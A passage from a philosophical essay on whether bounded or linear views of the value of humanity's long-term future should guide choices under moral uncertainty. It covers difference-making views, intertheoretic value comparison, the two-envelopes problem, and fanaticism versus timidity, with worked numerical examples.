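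A defender of a non-additive theory could reply that only our causal future should count. Tarsney and Thomas object that this abandons the idea of making the world as a whole better. Counting only our causal future can also set people with the same theory against each other. Suppose Ann and Ben each maximize average welfare in their own future. Ann can create one person at welfare 0 who will die before Ben chooses, or one person at −1 who will still be alive then. Ben can then create three people at 5 or one person at 6. If Ann creates the person at 0, that person doesn't affect Ben's average, so he creates the one at 6, which gives Ann an average of 3. If she creates the person at −1, Ben does better by creating three people at 5, and both get an average of 3.5. So Ann creates the person at −1, although both would have preferred the person at 0 followed by three at 5, with averages of 3.75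 for Ann and 5 for Ben.

### A limit on the difference humanity makes

A difference-making view measures x from what would have happened without humanity, so it keeps its curvature whatever the rest of the universe contains. That is why the bounded view in the running example did not need to include W. The main drawback is that such a view can rank one prospect above another that is at least as likely to reach every level of total value.

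Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2022) show this with a coin toss in *On the desire to make a difference*. Someone can do nothing, choose A, or choose B, where s is some positive bonus.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Total good if she does nothing | 10 | 0 |
| Total good with A | 20 | 10 |
| Total good with B | 10 | 20 + s |
| Difference A makes | 10 | 10 |
| Difference B makes | 0 | 20 + s |

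A leads to a total of 10 or 20 with equal chances, and B to a total of 10 or 20 + s. B *stochastically dominates* A, meaning that it gives at least as high a chance of reaching any total, and a higher chance of exceeding 20. But A is certain to make a difference of 10, while B might make none, so anyone averse to risk in the difference she makes will prefer A when s is small.

A low limit makes this much worse. Suppose ten units is one star system's worth of good. On the bounded view in the running example, A's difference is worth 0.8 and B's is worth less than 0.5 no matter how large s is, so A ranks higher even if the bonus is everything in the affectable universe.

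Independent uncertainty about the rest of the universe can have the same effect as the coin toss, which may look contrived because it decides both what B achieves and how good things are elsewhere. Suppose one option guarantees one well-used star system, and the other gives an even chance of all 10^22 or extinction. On the difference-making view the certainty is better, by 0.8 to 0.5. When the unknown background W is added to both, the gamble stochastically dominates the certainty if, for every total t, W is at least as likely to lie between t − 10^22 and t − 1 as between t − 1 and t. The first interval is about 10^22 times as long as the second, so a smooth, widely spread distribution will meet the condition as long as its tails do not fall away too fast. *Exceeding Expectations* (2018) argues that our uncertainty about the size of the universe has a tail much heavier than an exponential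 one, and that uncertainty about total welfare elsewhere will be similarly wide in both directions if we give some probability to average welfare being positive and some to its being negative. The condition would fail for someone certain that W could not be below zero, because her distribution would have a sharp lower edge.

Greaves and colleagues also show that people with such preferences can jointly produce an outcome that is certain to be worse than another they could have had. Their example involves two donors, but it also works for two civilisations that both accept the difference-making view. Each can secure one star system or take an even chance of 10^22, and exactly one of the two gambles will succeed. Each chooses the safe option, so together they get two well-used star systems, when they would have been certain to get 10^22 if both had gambled.

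One response, proposed in the forum post *Better difference-making views*, is to sort each option's outcomes from worst to best before taking differences, rather than comparing them state by state. The worst outcome of acting is then compared with the worst outcome of doing nothing, and the best with the best. In the coin toss, A makes a difference of 10 in both comparisons, and B makes differences of 10 and 10 + s, so B ranks higher, as it should. The post concedes that under most views of the kind it proposes, how two options compare can depend on whether a third is available.

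Greaves and colleagues stop short of calling difference-making preferences wrong. They conclude that risk-averse preferences of this kind cannot express pure benevolence, though they may express other motives, such as wanting one's life to have meaning. This defence is weaker for an axiology, which is meant to rank prospects by how good they are for the world. Applying the limit to the whole universe avoids the problem, since value then never falls as the total good rises, but it makes the view's practical verdicts depend on guesses about W.

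### Uncertainty about the saturation scale

Someone who accepts a difference-making limit and gives the linear view no credence may still be unsure how large k is. Suppose she has a credence of 0.9 that value levels off at the scale of one star system, 0.09 at the scale of the Milky Way, and 0.01 at the scale of the affectable universe. If the views are put on a common scale by making them agree about small quantities, each view's limit is its own k. Weighted by credence, the best feasible future is then worth 0.56 star systems on the smallest scale, 2.8 × 10^10 on the galactic one and 5 × 10^19 on the largest. The view she thinks 1% likely accounts for almost all of the total, and her break-even probability is about 10^-20.

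The result also doesn't depend on those particular credences. If she spread her credence evenly over the orders of magnitude between one star system and 10^22, views in the top order of magnitude would account for nearly nine-tenths of the value of the best feasible future, and her break-even probability would be about 6 × 10^-21. Views with k far above N are practically linear over the feasible range, and they cannot add much more because a future with N star systems is worth at most N on any of them.

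She would have to be almost certain of the star-system view for it to dominate. At a credence of only two in a trillion, the galaxy-scale view already contributes as much as the star-system view to the value of the best feasible future. The intuition that common-sense utopia is already close to the best is evidence for a small k, but it is hardly strong enough to justify that much certainty.

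## Whether the two views can be measured on one scale

So far, the linear view has swamped the bounded one on the assumption that both assign the same value to the first good lives. That assumption is an *intertheoretic comparison*, a claim about how large a difference in value on one moral view is compared with a difference in value on another. Neither view implies such a comparison, because each fixes only the ratios between its own differences in value. Anyone who wants to add values across the two views therefore needs a way to convert between their scales that comes from outside both.

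### Where to join the scales

Call the gap in value between extinction and the best feasible future a view's *stakes*, and let R be the linear view's stakes divided by the bounded view's. With credence p in the linear view, MEC gives a combined break-even probability of

(p·R·10^-22 + (1 − p)·0.8) / (p·R + (1 − p)).

This is an average of the two views' separate figures, 10^-22 and 0.8, with each view weighted by its credence multiplied by its stakes. One way to set R is to pick some future and assume the views agree about how much better it is than extinction. The table does this for four futures, with credence split evenly between the views.

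| The views agree about | R | Combined break-even probability |
|---|---|---|
| The first few good lives | 1.6 × 10^22 | 1.5 × 10^-22 |
| Common-sense utopia | 8 × 10^21 | 2 × 10^-22 |
| A flourishing Milky Way | 2 × 10^10 | 4 × 10^-11 |
| The best feasible future | 1 | 0.4 |

The person's credences and each view's ranking of prospects are the same in every row. Only the joining point differs, and this changes the answer by more than 21 orders of magnitude.

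Moorhouse and MacAskill call the choice in the bottom row "entirely arbitrary", and they object that it makes the linear view's weight depend on astronomy. Around the 1920s, cosmologists began to realise that the affectable universe was over a billion times larger than they had thought. Someone who equated the two views' stakes would then have had to give the linear view less than a billionth of its former weight in choices about projects of a known size. That does seem absurd, since on the linear view, finding more stars doesn't make a star system's inhabitants any less valuable. But the objection doesn't favour any one of the other three rows, which all join the views at a future of fixed size.

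### The two-envelopes problem

If someone is unsure where to join the scales, averaging over the possibilities raises a problem familiar from a puzzle about money. One of two envelopes contains twice as much as the other, and you are holding one of them. The other seems equally likely to contain double your amount or half of it, which makes its expected contents 1.25 times yours, so you should swap. But by the same reasoning, you should then swap back. The mistake is to use "your amount" as a unit, because your amount is smaller when the other envelope holds double. In dollars, you gain or lose the same sum by swapping, so the argument for swapping fails.

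Suppose a person has even credence in the two views and thinks they are equally likely to agree about common-sense utopia or about the best feasible future. If she measures value in linear units, the bounded view's limit is worth either 1.25 star systems or 10^22 of them. The average is 5 × 10^21, half of the linear view's stakes, and her break-even probability is 0.27. If she instead uses the bounded view's limit as her unit, the linear view's stakes are either 8 × 10^21 or 1. The average is 4 × 10^21, and her break-even probability is 3 × 10^-22.

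So the expectation depends on which view's unit she holds fixed. With money, she can use dollars to tell which calculation is right. To tell which is right here, she would need something whose value is the same whichever view is true.

### Amplified theories

Sceptics about intertheoretic comparison, including Gracely, Gustafsson and Torpman, hold that different moral theories share no common scale of value. MacAskill and colleagues set out the most general argument for this scepticism. If a theory's differences in value consist only in its ranking of prospects, then its unit is purely conventional, and it is meaningless to call a difference on one theory larger than a difference on another.

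They reply that two theories can rank every prospect identically and still differ in how much is at stake according to each. They call one theory an *amplified* version of another if the ratios between differences in value are the same but every difference is larger. Their example is a woman who thinks that everyone's welfare matters, but that her ties to family and friends give their welfare extra value. She then comes to believe that everyone's welfare is equally valuable. She might have concluded that her friends matter less than she had thought, because the ties never added anything, or that strangers matter more, because she stands in the same relation to all human beings.

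Both routes lead to a utilitarian ranking, but the second theory is an amplified version of the first. It would be fitting to respond to the first with disappointment and to the second with a new sense of connection to strangers. Under MEC, someone with 80% credence in a non-consequentialist theory and 20% in the second theory would side with utilitarianism more often than if that 20% were in the first.

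MacAskill's *Normative Uncertainty* (2014) states that a moral theory often explains what value is and where it comes from, as well as ranking options. A sceptic could accept that the two views explain value differently and still deny that the difference has a size. This is harder to deny in simpler cases. For example, Susan, a doctor, is unsure between two theories that differ only on the value of chimpanzees' welfare. It would be strange to insist that nobody can say whether the welfare of Anne, her human patient, has the same value on both theories.

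If amplified theories are possible, the rows of the table describe different bounded views, and a person can divide her credence among them. MacAskill and colleagues recommend doing this for *prioritarianism*, the view that benefits matter more the worse off the recipient is. They think very little credence should go to a version on which an extra year of healthy life for a typical person in a rich country is worth a million times as much as on utilitarianism. By the same standard, the bottom row seems to deserve very little credence, because it requires the first good lives to be worth 1.6 × 10^22 times as much on the bounded view as on the linear one.

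Small credences in extreme versions of the views could still matter a lot. Suppose the two views agree about the first good lives, but the person gives a billionth of her credence in the bounded view to a version amplified 1.6 × 10^22 times. The bounded view's expected limit then rises from 0.62 to 10^13 star systems, and her break-even probability rises from 1.5 × 10^-22 to 8 × 10^-10. If she also gives a billionth of her credence in the linear view to a version amplified by the same factor, the break-even probability falls back to 1.5 × 10^-22. Amplification therefore helps the bounded view only if she has a reason to think extreme versions of it are more likely than extreme versions of the linear view.

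### What could make one exchange rate correct

MacAskill and colleagues favour a *universal scale* of choiceworthiness, which exists independently of the theories and on which all of them have a place. The philosopher Jennifer Carr, in *The Hard Problem of Intertheoretic Comparisons*, says MacAskill models this scale on electric charge. Physicists can measure charge in different units, but an object has its charge whatever the unit, and that is why one object can have more charge than another.

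On this account, there is a fact about how much the first good lives are worth on each view, but the account doesn't specify it. We still have to judge which version of each view is most plausible, and the reasons for holding the view are the best guide. One reason for holding a bounded view was that near-duplicates add less and less value. The first flourishing world duplicates nothing, so it should have its full value, which favours joining the scales at small quantities. Another reason was the judgment that one shouldn't gamble a guaranteed common-sense utopia on a 0.001% chance of something far larger. That judgment constrains the shape of the value curve but not its height, so someone who accepts a limit only for this reason has little basis for choosing where to join the scales. MacAskill (2019), in *Practical ethics given moral uncertainty*, warns that people can reasonably endorse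 a variety of intertheoretic comparisons, so practical conclusions don't follow directly from moral uncertainty.

Another approach is to compare theories using what they agree on. Andrew Sepielli once proposed that if two theories agree on the ratio between two differences in value, they also agree on the size of those differences. MacAskill and colleagues show that this leads to contradictions. Suppose one theory values a life at its length in years, and another at the square root of that length. Saving either of two 16-year-olds would give that person nine more years. Both theories imply that saving the second adds as much value as saving the first, so by Sepielli's rule they agree on how much value saving one person adds. That amount is nine units on the first theory and one on the square-root theory, so one square-root unit is worth nine of the other. If the two people are 64, the same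 reasoning makes a square-root unit worth nearly twice as much.

Comparing the linear and bounded views raises the same problem in a more extreme form, because any smooth curve is almost straight over a short enough stretch. If the views agree on the value of the first star system, R is 8 × 10^21. If they instead agree on how much value the thirty-third adds to the first thirty-two, nearly three times as much is at stake on the bounded view as on the linear one.

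Tarsney, in *Intertheoretic Value Comparison*, bases comparisons on the content of theories instead. His example is Clara, who is sure that pleasure is valuable in itself but unsure whether beauty is. She gives credence p to a theory on which only pleasure counts and 1 − p to one on which both do. Tarsney defines a unit of beauty as the amount that is worth one unit of pleasure on the second theory. Since both theories give the same account of pleasure's value, Clara can rank options by

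pleasure + (1 − p)·beauty.

The linear and bounded views may share even more than Clara's theories do. They could have the same theory of wellbeing, and so agree on how good a life is for the person living it, and differ only in how they add lives up. But they would still disagree about how much a life adds to the value of the world, so a shared theory of wellbeing isn't enough to justify giving a single good life the same value on both views, though it may seem to favour doing so.

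Another of Tarsney's cases is closer to this one. Simone is unsure between utilitarianism and a theory that gives double weight to the interests of people below some threshold of wellbeing. The second theory might give the worse off more weight than utilitarianism does, or it might give the better off less. If it adds a concern for fairness to the ordinary value of wellbeing, it gives the worse off more. If nothing explains the double weight, Tarsney thinks Simone can still assume that the worse off get at least as much weight as under utilitarianism and the better off get no more. The worse off then get between one and two times their utilitarian weight, which is precise enough to settle many choices.

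Similar limits barely narrow the comparison between the linear and bounded views. Suppose that the first good lives count for at least as much on the bounded view as on the linear one, and the last for no more. In the running example, the first lives could then be worth anything from 1 to 5^(10^22) times as much on the bounded view, a number with about 7 × 10^21 digits. Every row of the table falls within that range, so only an explanation of why value levels off could narrow it. On the duplication account, for example, the first worlds count for as much as on the linear view, and later ones count for less. If the bounded view instead added further value just for humanity flourishing somewhere, the early worlds would count for more.

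Tarsney also notes that shared content may not be enough if a person's moral views depend on different ideas about what morality is. Someone could easily accept the linear view only on the assumption that theoretical arguments such as separability help to uncover objective moral truths, and accept the bounded view on the assumption that morality just organises our considered reactions to cases. A good life might then have a different kind of value on each view, even if both include the same theory of wellbeing.

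On Stefan Riedener's constructivist account, comparisons between theories result from ideal deliberation about what one ought to do given one's uncertainty, and don't hold independently of people who are uncertain. Norms for forming beliefs govern this deliberation. Riedener (2020), in *An axiomatic approach to axiological uncertainty*, gives a theorem that shows how this could work. Suppose that each axiology and the ranking of options in light of one's uncertainty satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions, and that this ranking respects any agreement among the axiologies (a Pareto condition). Then the ranking has an essentially unique representation as a sum of expected values across axiologies. Riedener (2021), in *Uncertain Values*, develops the approach at book length.

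For the linear and bounded views, one can read the exchange rate off a single judgment. With even credence, a break-even probability of q implies

R = (0.8 − q) / (q − 10^-22).

Someone who concludes after careful thought that she would give up common-sense utopia for a one-in-a-thousand chance of the best feasible future, but not for a smaller chance, has an R of about 800. The same rate has to apply to all her other choices, however sensible a compromise it looks in this one. At this rate, the bounded view's limit is worth about 10^19 star systems. To give up one star system for certain for a chance of two, she would have to demand a probability of 0.83, the same as someone who gave the linear view no credence. The figure was 0.58 when the views agreed about the first good lives.

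If she derives an exchange rate from her verdicts, she also can't use it to justify them. Tarsney similarly objects that Jacob Ross's proposal, which works backwards from judgments about what it is rational to do, doesn't explain why the resulting comparisons hold. A constructivist can answer that the norms of deliberation constrain the verdicts and that no deeper fact is needed. The account then depends on whether those norms are strong enough to rule out most rows of the table.

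### A chain of comparisons

Moorhouse and MacAskill try to connect the two views through a third. Their argument involves bads such as suffering, which the running example leaves out. On the linear view, goods and bads both count in proportion to their quantity. On an *upper-bounded view*, the value of goods levels off but bads can make things worse without limit. On a *doubly bounded view*, there is a limit in both directions. They illustrate the three with these values, in which 0.0001 stands in for a much smaller number:

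| Future | Linear | Upper-bounded | Doubly bounded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best feasible future | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Common-sense utopia | 0.0001 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Extinction | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Worst feasible future | −1 | −10,000 | −1 |

The linear and upper-bounded views give the same answer in any choice that involves only bads, from which Moorhouse and MacAskill infer that bads are equally bad on both views. The upper-bounded and doubly bounded views give the same answer in any choice between futures at least as good as extinction, and any reason for putting the upper limit in one place rather than another applies equally to both, so the distance from zero to the limit is the same on both. Together, the two comparisons give an exchange rate between the linear and doubly bounded views.

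We have to multiply the linear column by 10,000 to make the linear view match the upper-bounded one on the worst feasible future. The best feasible future is then worth 10,000 on the linear view and 1 on the other two. Common-sense utopia is worth 1 on the linear view and 0.8 on the others, so the chain gives almost the same result as joining the scales at common-sense utopia. With a third of one's credence in each view, the break-even probability is 0.00026, compared with 0.53 if the columns are averaged without rescaling.

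The difference can reverse a decision. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare a safe option with an ambitious one. The safe option has a 90% chance of common-sense utopia, 5% of eutopia and 5% of extinction. The ambitious one has a 70% chance of eutopia, 20% of extinction and 10% of dystopia. If we treat eutopia and dystopia as the best and worst feasible futures, the expected values from the unscaled columns are 0.53 for the safe option and −333 for the ambitious one. With the chain, they are about 167 for the safe option and 1,667 for the ambitious one.

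The comparison about bads is plausible, but agreement in choices doesn't establish it. If we doubled every value on the upper-bounded view, it would still agree with the linear view in every choice that involves only bads. Moorhouse and MacAskill also argue that if we keep lowering the upper limit, we approach *strict negative utilitarianism*, on which only bads count, and that this view plausibly agrees with ordinary utilitarianism about how bad they are. But this sequence holds the badness of bads fixed while the value of goods shrinks, and we could produce the same rankings by holding the limit on goods fixed and making bads worse and worse. The content of the views supports the comparison better, since it is natural to describe a negative utilitarian as someone who accepts what utilitarians believe about suffering and rejects what they believe about happiness.

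The comparison about goods needs similar support. Even if value levels off over about one solar system on both views, it could level off at different heights. The argument for equal heights is that both views give the same account of why goods are good, and that the doubly bounded view only adds a claim about very large quantities of bads.

Even if both comparisons hold, combining them could conflict with a more direct comparison. MacAskill and colleagues give an example with three theories, each of which assigns value to two goods. On the first, a unit of pleasure is worth a unit of knowledge; on the second, a unit of knowledge is worth a unit of beauty; and on the third, a unit of beauty is worth two units of pleasure. If each good has the same value on both theories that include it, a unit of beauty must be worth both one unit of pleasure and two.

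We can test the chain for this kind of conflict by taking a different route, through a view with a limit on bads but none on goods. This view would agree with the linear view about goods and with the doubly bounded view about bads. If one unit of goods offsets one unit of bads on every view when quantities are small, both routes give the same exchange rate, as does equating the first good lives directly. If it instead took ten units of goods to offset one of bads on the three bounded views, but still one on the linear view, the two routes would give rates that differ by a factor of ten.

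A factor of ten hardly matters when R is around 10^22. It is also about as large as MacAskill would expect, since he estimates that, under moral uncertainty, bads deserve roughly four to ten times the weight of goods. Agreement about bads and agreement about goods can therefore be combined without serious conflict. The weak point of the argument is the inference from shared content to equal size, which a direct comparison of the first good lives also relies on.

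### The remaining case for scepticism

Brian Hedden argues that even natural comparisons have unacceptable results. Suppose a unit of total wellbeing on the total view is worth a unit of average wellbeing on the average view, and a policy would raise the world's population from 6 billion to 24 billion while halving average happiness. MEC then recommends the policy unless one's credence in the total view is below about one in 12 billion. Hedden adds that changing the units doesn't help, since it only shifts the population sizes at which each view swamps the other.

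The same is true of the linear and bounded views. Lowering R from 1.6 × 10^22 to 800 only changes the size of future at which their stakes are comparable, from about one star system to about 10^19 star systems.

MacAskill and colleagues reply that swamping is no evidence against a comparison. Before the first atomic test, the physicist Edward Teller suggested that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Until physicists had done the calculations, that possibility would have dominated any estimate of the test's expected value, but nobody would have concluded that destroying the planet must be less bad than it seemed. This is a good answer to the claim that the comparison must be wrong, but it doesn't show that one should maximize expected choiceworthiness even if the comparison is correct.

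Gracely, Gustafsson and Torpman favor following the theory one finds most credible, which requires no comparisons between theories. A common objection is that this rule ignores a less credible theory on which much more is at stake. This objection is meaningless if stakes can't be compared across theories, but the rule's results still depend on how one distinguishes theories. According to Tarsney, Gustafsson and Torpman count two theories as distinct unless the person is certain that they will never recommend different things, so bounded views with slightly different saturation scales are distinct. Someone who spread 99% credence evenly over a thousand such views and put the other 1% in the linear view would then have to follow the linear view.

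Tarsney would compare theories where their shared content allows it. He would use another rule, such as following the best guess, only between groups that can't be compared. He points out that incomparability also arises without moral uncertainty, for instance between patriotic and family duties, and that nobody thinks investors should therefore stop maximizing expected returns. All bounded views with the same theory of wellbeing would presumably belong to one group, which would remove the problem of the thousand saturation scales. If the linear view belonged to another group, someone who gave the two groups equal credence would have no best guess to follow.

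Carr calls finding a common unit for theories with precise values the "easy problem", and is optimistic about solving it. The "hard problem" concerns theories that only rank options, without implying how much better one is than another. Carr doubts that many credible theories are like this. A purely ordinal theory could rank giving $5,000 to a malaria charity above giving $4,999, and both above bombing a school, but it couldn't imply that the bombing is *much* worse.

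Carr's solution is to represent a theory with a set of value functions and treat its values as imprecise where the functions differ. Both views in the running example have precise values, so they pose only the easy problem. But many people drawn to a bounded view believe only that common-sense utopia is most of the way to the best feasible future, and would consider the figure of 0.8 too precise.

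The exchange rate, R, could also be imprecise. Suppose it is indeterminate where R falls in the range from 1 to 8 × 10^21. If credence is split evenly between the two views, the break-even probability is indeterminate between 2 × 10^-22 and 0.4. A gamble with a 50% chance of the best feasible future is better than a guaranteed common-sense utopia at every rate in the range. A gamble with a 0.001% chance is better at some rates and worse at others, so neither option is determinately better.

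## Whether accepting bounded value prevents domination by tiny chances

Many people adopt a bounded view to avoid fanaticism, since a limit on value also limits what a tiny chance can be worth. Avoiding fanaticism this way has drawbacks even for someone certain that value is bounded, and it may not work at all for someone who only leans toward that view.

### The devil's deals

Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, imagine someone on their deathbed who holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999. Each later offer multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999.

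| Trades accepted | Years of happy life | Probability of getting them |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.999 |
| 2 | 100 | 0.998 |
| 1,000 | 10^1,000 | 0.37 |
| 50,000 | 10^50,000 | less than 10^-21 |

Every trade looks excellent, but anyone who accepts them all gives up a certain year of life and almost certainly dies that night. Beckstead and Thomas show that any theory of the value of gambles must have at least one of three unwelcome properties:

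- Recklessness: for any guaranteed payoff and any probability above zero, there is a finite payoff large enough that getting it with that probability is better than the guarantee.
- Timidity: there are cases where no increase in a payoff, however large, makes up for a very slight fall in its probability.
- Intransitivity: A can be better than B and B better than C without A being better than C.

If a theory isn't timid, some sequence of improving trades leads from a certain payoff to a gamble with any chance of winning, however small. If the theory is also transitive, the last gamble is better than the certain payoff, which makes the theory reckless. Recklessness is a precise form of fanaticism. For anyone who maximizes expected value, recklessness amounts to value having no upper limit, and timidity to value having one.

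Now suppose the devil offers well-used star systems as prizes. On the bounded view in the running example, the first trade raises expected value from 0.8 to 0.999. The second lowers it to 0.998, because a hundred star systems are worth hardly more than ten. On this view, one should reject the second trade even if the prize were the whole affectable universe.

The linear view favours every trade. If each trade made the prize ten times larger, 22 trades would exhaust the affectable universe, and the chance of success would still be 98%. But the linear view also favours trades that enlarge the prize by only 0.2% for the same loss of probability, and a series of those would end with a one-in-100-billion chance of the best feasible future.

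### What timidity costs

Timid theories can be extremely averse to risk even when the probabilities are ordinary. Suppose a coin toss decides humanity's future. The first option gives ten well-used star systems on heads and a lone community of 7,000 happy people on tails. The second gives all 10^22 star systems on heads and extinction on tails. The bounded view in the running example favours the first option, because ten star systems fall short of the limit by only 1.0 × 10^-7, while 7,000 people are worth 1.1 × 10^-7 (at common-sense utopia's 100 billion people per star system).

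Rejecting one of the devil's trades also means rejecting a series of changes that each look like an improvement. Suppose someone thinks a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives is at least as good as a 9.9% chance of saving any number. We could alter the 10% chance so that, if it succeeds, it saves 10,000 lives in 99 cases out of 100 and 999 lives in the other. That seems clearly better. We could then raise the 10,000 to 100,000 and lower the 999 to 998, and so on. After 1,000 changes, there is a 9.9% chance of saving 10^1,003 lives, and otherwise no one is saved. If each change was an improvement, this must be better than the original 10% chance, which contradicts the original judgment.

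Even on a bounded view, tiny chances can determine which option is best. Beckstead and Thomas describe a utopia whose historians can't quite rule out a conspiracy to hide a horrible past. If the limit applies to the value of all of history and the past was good, further benefits add almost nothing. A policy that helps a few people only if the conspiracy theory is true can therefore rank above one that helps everyone if it is false.

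The exponential curve in the running example has the same problem if its limit applies to the whole universe. Suppose someone is 99.999% sure that ten star systems' worth of good exists elsewhere, and assigns the other 0.001% to there being none. That 0.001% chance accounts for 99% of the expected value of one more well-used star system. A difference-making view avoids this, but it can rank an option above one that stochastically dominates it.

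### Any credence in an unbounded theory

Someone certain of a bounded view might accept these drawbacks in order to prevent domination by tiny chances. Baker (2024), in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, argues that a morally uncertain person who uses MEC can't rely on getting that protection. MacAskill and colleagues had suggested that the best solution to fanaticism about ordinary risks would probably work for moral uncertainty too. But in ordinary decision theory an agent has only one utility function, so bounding that function is enough. Under MEC, each moral theory brings its own function, and bounding one leaves the others unchanged, so bounding helps only if every theory in which the person has any credence is bounded.

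Total welfarism, on which choiceworthiness is the expected sum of wellbeing, is unbounded. Baker cites the philosopher Bradley Monton's remark that one can always consider more orphans who could benefit from a decision, and that each one's wellbeing matters just as much as that of the orphans already counted. One could devise a version of consequentialism on which choiceworthiness approaches a limit as expected wellbeing rises, but this would only add a rival theory, and a morally uncertain person would still have some credence in the unbounded one.

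Beckstead and Thomas reach the same conclusion without comparing the sizes of value differences across theories. Like Riedener, they draw on a theorem of the economist John Harsanyi. If a person's preferences satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions and respect any agreement among the theories, her utility function must be a weighted sum of theirs,

u = α₁u₁ + α₂u₂ + … + αₙuₙ,

with every weight above zero. If any of the functions has no upper limit, neither does the sum (unless another theory happens to cancel it out), so her preferences are reckless.

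This holds for any weights, but the weights determine how large a prize has to be before the recklessness matters. Suppose someone has equal credence in the linear and bounded views. If the views agree about the value of the first good lives, she should prefer a one-in-a-million chance of about 1.5 million star systems to a guaranteed common-sense utopia. If she instead treats the two views' total stakes as equal, the prize would have to be 8 × 10^27 star systems, 800,000 times as many as humanity could ever reach. Her preferences are still reckless, but at those odds she should prefer common-sense utopia to any prize within reach.

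### Arguments that unbounded utilities are irrational

The problem would disappear if she could rule out unbounded theories altogether, and several arguments are meant to show that unbounded utilities are incoherent. One, by the philosopher Vann McGee, uses a *Dutch book*, a set of bets that a person would accept one by one but that together guarantee a loss. According to the essay *Trust in Bayes*, the argument needs only a utility function that grows without limit, which doesn't have to be linear or assign infinite utility to anything. In a simple version, someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads.

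| Bet | Loss | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 if the first heads is on toss 1 | 3 if it is on toss 2 |
| 2 | 4 if the first heads is on toss 2 | 9 if it is on toss 3 |
| 3 | 10 if the first heads is on toss 3 | 21 if it is on toss 4 |

The series continues, with each gain one more than twice the loss in the same bet, and each new loss one more than the previous gain. Each gain is half as likely as the loss in the same bet, so every bet has positive expected utility. But anyone who accepts all of them ends up one unit worse off, no matter when heads first appears. With bounded utility, the stakes can't keep doubling, so the series has to stop, and no later loss cancels the final gain.

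Jeffrey Russell and Yoaav Isaacs argue from the value of information. Russell (2021) explains in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism* that recklessness implies that some gambles, like the St. Petersburg game, are better than any of their possible outcomes. Suppose two such gambles are run independently, and the second has slightly higher payoffs. The second is better, but whatever it pays will be worse than the first gamble, which is still unplayed. So a person who chose the second would know in advance that learning its result would make her wish she had chosen the first. Bounded utilities never have this consequence.

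*Impossibility results for unbounded utilities* (Christiano, 2022) derives a contradiction without assuming a utility function or even transitivity. The argument starts with a baseline outcome X₀ and an endless series of better ones, X₁, X₂, X₄ and so on. Each is so much better than the one before that an even chance of it or X₀ beats having the one before for sure. A lottery gives a 1/2 chance of X₀, 1/4 of X₁, 1/8 of X₂, 1/16 of X₄, and so on. If each prize, including X₀, is replaced with an even chance of X₀ or the next outcome in the series, every prize gets better, so the lottery as a whole should too. But the overall chance of X₀ is now 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/16 + …, which is still 1/2, and the other probabilities are also unchanged, so the lottery would have to be better than itself.

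These arguments all involve infinitely many bets or possible outcomes, and defenders of unbounded utility tend to object to this. Commenters on Christiano's post suggested that unbounded utilities are coherent if extreme outcomes are improbable enough, or if people only have to rank finite combinations of gambles. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky replied to McGee that "the utility function is not up for grabs", since he values more life without any upper limit.

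Baker doesn't try to settle whether utility is bounded, but argues that it is unreasonable to be certain that it is, because it seems rationally permissible to value each additional happy day as much as the last and to be risk-neutral in pursuing such days. Anyone with any doubt that utility is bounded still has to include unbounded theories in the calculation.

Even a decisive argument for bounded utility would achieve little in the running example. It would show only that utility has a limit, which makes no practical difference if reaching that limit would take far more resources than are available.

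### Disregarding theories known to be false

According to *knowledge-first decision theory*, people may ignore possibilities they know to be false, even if their credence in them isn't quite zero. This would explain why nobody should hand over a wallet to a stranger who promises astronomical benefits. To protect MEC in the same way, a person would have to know that every moral theory with enormous stakes is false.

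Some theories absolutely forbid acts such as murder, and it is natural to interpret them as assigning those acts infinitely negative choiceworthiness. Baker thinks nobody knows that all such theories are false, and that claiming to know it would be overconfident when philosophers as serious as Kant and Elizabeth Anscombe defended absolute prohibitions. Baker says much the same about total welfarism.

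Amplified theories are even harder to rule out, because each is as simple as the original and explains its verdicts equally well. Only a bare intuition about how much is at stake could count against an amplified theory, and Baker doubts that such intuitions amount to knowledge.

Baker also argues from margins for error. Suppose a hall contains exactly fifty people, and someone judges at a glance that it contains at least fifty. They don't know this, because they could easily have made the same judgment if there had been forty-nine. Similarly, suppose a theory counts as fanatical once its stakes are amplified by a factor of k. Someone who rejected the version at exactly k as fanatical could easily have rejected a version just below k for the same reason, so they don't know that the version at k is false.

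This argument protects only theories close to the threshold. A person can know at a glance that a hall doesn't contain a million people, and might similarly know that a theory amplified a trillion times beyond k is false. A stronger argument is that an amplified theory has the same explanatory merits as the original, since this applies at any degree of amplification. The linear view needs neither defence, since someone with a credence of 0.5 in it clearly doesn't know that it is false.

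### Ignoring very small probabilities

Nicolaus Bernoulli proposed in 1714 that people treat very small probabilities as zero. The first difficulty with this proposal is deciding what counts as a single outcome. A 50% chance of ten happy years can be divided into many slightly different ways those years could go, each very improbable. Treating each of their probabilities as zero would make the whole chance worthless.

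Beckstead and Thomas repair the rule by ignoring only the best and worst extremes of a gamble's possible outcomes, except to break ties. Strangely, though, the repaired rule ranks a chance of creating 10^80 lives no higher than a chance of creating one life if the first chance is just below the rule's threshold and the second is just above it.

Baker lists several objections to discounting in general. Isaacs points out that it treats a guaranteed penny and a near-certain penny with a tiny chance of doom as equally good. Petra Kosonen argues that discounters must either violate dominance principles or be vulnerable to *money pumps*, series of trades that they would accept one by one but are certain to leave them worse off. Pietro Cibinel argues that discounting either fails to prevent fanaticism or ranks options in a circle.

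Small risks can add up. Suppose a homeowner ignores chances below one in 1,000, and someone is about to draw one of 10,000 raffle tickets. The homeowner can earn a penny by agreeing to forfeit the house if ticket 1 is drawn, another penny for ticket 2, and so on through all 10,000. A homeowner who judges each offer separately will accept them all and lose the house for $100.

Nicholas Smith defends discounting by arguing that a practical rule can't require infinite precision, so people must be free to treat probabilities close enough to zero as zero. Wilkinson (2022), in *In Defense of Fanaticism*, replies that the same tolerance would apply to any threshold, so if people may ignore probabilities below ε, they may also ignore those below 2ε, then 3ε, and eventually all of them.

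Giving small probabilities less weight without ignoring them only makes fanaticism less extreme. If someone with equal credence in the two views squared the chance of winning before multiplying it by the prize, her break-even probability would rise from 1.5 × 10^-22 to about 10^-11.

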